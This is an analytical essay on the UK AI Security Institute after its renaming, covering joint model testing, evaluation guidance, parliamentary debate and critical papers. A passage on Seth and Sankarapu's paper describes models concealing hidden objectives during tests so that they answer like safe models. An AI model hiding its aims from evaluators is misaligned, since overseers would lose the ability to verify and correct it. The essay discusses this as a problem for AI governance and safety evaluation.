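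Nearly two years after the renaming, the institute's most public warning was about AI systems that people might fail to control. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister in November on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes them as saying that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they said they were highly uncertain. They also thought that current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

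### The US centre and the network

There is less evidence about the US centre, but it points to a focus on security. In September 2025 the centre worked with the British institute on security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI says the model trailed the leading closed American models. Both projects fit the tasks Howard Lutnick had set, since one concerned demonstrable security flaws and the other a foreign competitor.

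Neither project dealt with bias or wider societal harm. But two joint projects are too few to show what the centre's whole programme covers, and Britain would naturally join in where the two remits overlap. The projects do show that technical cooperation continued after both renamings. The same two bodies had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the models were released.

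The network's joint testing also continued after the national renamings. On 17 July 2025 the British institute announced the results of an international exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise did not fit entirely within a security agenda. All three topics can count as security, but an agent may also leak a patient's records by mistake, without an attacker.

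The network's two later entries in the British list, from February and July 2026, are about how to evaluate AI and not about a particular harm. The July entry announced the network's first best-practice guidance, which members completed around the time of their meeting in Seoul. They wrote it for outside evaluators, such as companies and research groups that test models they did not build. It covers four stages of a test:

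- deciding what the evaluation is for and choosing suitable benchmarks;
- making results comparable, by controlling both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the rules for scoring them;
- working out how to get the best performance from the model, because a badly run test can make it look less capable than it is;
- keeping records and finding errors while the test is running.

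Three members published companion papers. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete AI system, which can behave differently from the model inside it, in realistic conditions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for openness about methods, except where details of chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tests might help an attacker. France's INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking what decision their results would inform.

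According to UK AISI's summary, the guidance does not prioritise some harms over others, so it does not show whether members stopped studying any risk. Members plan to focus next on the capabilities of AI agents, a subject that covers both misuse and loss of control.

Multilingual testing has become harder to find. UK AISI introduces the guidance by noting that people use AI across borders and languages, but language is not one of the guidance's four subjects, and no companion paper focuses on it. RealityTest shows that the British institute, at least, still tested in several languages in 2026. It is unclear whether the network as a whole treated multilingual testing as a priority. Such testing would matter most to members such as Kenya and Singapore, whose people use AI in languages that American and British evaluators may not test.

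Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities published the same month, covers a broader list of subjects. It has sections on assessing loss of control, predicting the effects of AI after release, and building societal resilience. The subtitle calls for a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" and leaves out "safe", but here too the document still covers safety. However, the priorities do not oblige any government to pay for the research.

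### Two papers that describe a retreat

Two papers from 2026 make the best case that something important was lost. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost grades six ways of governing AI on six criteria, from "strong" to "failing". Rost grades the British institute as "strained" on whether the people affected by decisions can challenge them, partly because the change from "safety" to "security" took civil society's concerns out of the institute's scope.

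Rost is right about bias, but also says that the institute excluded "broader societal harms". The research agenda, the grants and the studies of persuasion and emotional dependence contradict that. Rost adds that the network has weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments, but does not say which ones. The assessment of Kimi K3, published about three months after the paper, shows that the United States had not given up joint testing altogether, though it may have left exercises that involved more countries.

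Rost gives the institute the paper's harshest grade, "failing", on the power to correct AI systems, because it has no legal power over companies. It had none when it was called the AI Safety Institute either, so the grade has little to do with the renaming.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) deals more with what any test can prove. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test will give the same answers as a model that has none. Governments are nevertheless starting to ask for evidence that models have no hidden objectives.

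They call the problem an "audit gap" and define it for each law or guideline *i*. *A*ᵢ is the level of access to a model that the required evidence depends on, and *V*ᵢ is the level that independent testers can normally get. Both are measured on a five-step scale, from lowest to highest: observing a model's behaviour, documents, partial access, full access to its internal workings, and access from within the state. There is a gap wherever *V*ᵢ is lower than *A*ᵢ. For example, a tester who can only send questions to a model cannot meet a requirement that depends on inspecting its internal workings.

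Seth and Sankarapu treat the renamings as signs of a "verification retreat". They group the new British and American names with the changing themes of the international summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley Park to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They accept that each change had its own cause, but argue that all of them moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

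This plausibly describes how politicians talked in 2025, but it is a much less convincing description of the British institute's work, for which the paper's evidence is mainly the institute's name. In November 2025 the institute reported on alignment tests of several Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It had also begun research on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, one of the techniques that Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to use. They themselves credit the institute with expanding voluntary access to models before release.

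Their technical objection still holds. More tests of the same kind would not prove that a model has no hidden aims, whatever the tester is called. The institute's directors seem to share some of this worry, since they told Burnham there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Kim Myuhng-joo's remark in October 2025 that the leading institutes were turning to security risks is some evidence from inside the network that the shared work narrowed. The British record suggests that the UK institute took on more security work while continuing its work on loss of control, but Kim may well have been right about the American centre.

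### Who has a say

It is harder to tell whether the institutes consulted fewer people, because nobody has counted whom they consulted before and after the renaming. In its research agenda, the British institute centres its policy work on other parts of the UK government, the US government and national security partners, and promises broader contact with the network and other governments. It does not list civil society among them. However, more than 150 outside reviewers helped assess the societal grants, and civil society organisations attended the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

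Companies have a closer relationship with the institute. It announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft support the Alignment Project. The institute has also tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so critics who want evaluators to be independent of industry have a reasonable complaint.

The institute was already this close to companies before the renaming. In 2024 it depended on them for access to unreleased models, and in September of that year it advertised an "invite-only" conference for companies and researchers. In February 2025, groups concerned with bias lost a formal reason to be included, which weakened their standing even if few of them had taken part before.

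### The British argument about powers in 2026

By autumn 2026, British politicians were arguing about whether an institute without legal powers was enough. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister about it in the House of Commons. Rost had pointed out in April that nobody was obliged to tell Parliament or the public when a company refused access, and in this case a newspaper reported it. The AJ Bell article still called the institute the "AI Safety Institute", nineteen months after it had changed its name.

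In September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested in July. In another parliamentary letter, published on the UK Parliament website, the writer asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and whether ministers were considering new legal requirements.

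Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but described its path as delicate. The concern in all these exchanges was whether the institute could get access to the models and make anyone act on its findings. Covering more subjects or keeping the old name would not have solved either problem.

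### More commitment to some risks, less to others

Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, responded to the directors' letter on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027, and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The government had just added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

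British commitment was clearly greater than in February 2025, measured by money and the prime minister's attention. It is unclear how much of the £500 million will go to the institute, and the compact is still only an aim. The commitment also does not yet include legal powers to match. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents research on loss of control as part of a flexible approach that avoids "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules".

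Under Burnham's principles, developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He also wanted AI to be a force for good, but did not mention discrimination. Support had therefore grown a great deal for work on loss of control and cyberattacks, while bias remained outside the institute's focus.

The shared international commitment to safety seems to have weakened. The Trump administration told its centre to defend American companies against foreign rules, and the network removed "safety", the purpose of its tests, from its name. Burnham's proposed compact could restore a shared purpose, but that would depend on the other G20 members, including the United States.

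### What can be traced to the renaming

Only two changes in the British programme, the exclusion of bias and the new team on criminal misuse, are directly connected to the renaming. Kyle announced both along with the new name, and all three are best seen as parts of the same policy shift.

The models' abilities explain the growth of cyber research and the 2026 alarm about loss of control better than the renaming does, and the timing supports this in both cases. Burnham's arrival may also have contributed. The Straits Times reports that he called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office, so his attention seems to have been a response to events as much as part of a plan he brought with him.

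A new US administration took office in January 2025 and renamed the institute less than five months later. Lutnick's instructions on foreign regulation and American dominance fit the administration's wider policy, and he could have given them without renaming the institute. The network members' reasons are too poorly documented to separate the effect of the new name from the disagreements that produced it.

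The Alignment Project offers a rough comparison because institutes with and without "safety" in their names supported the same research. Its backers include the British institute, which had dropped the word, the Canadian institute, which had kept it, and the Australian institute, which had newly adopted it.
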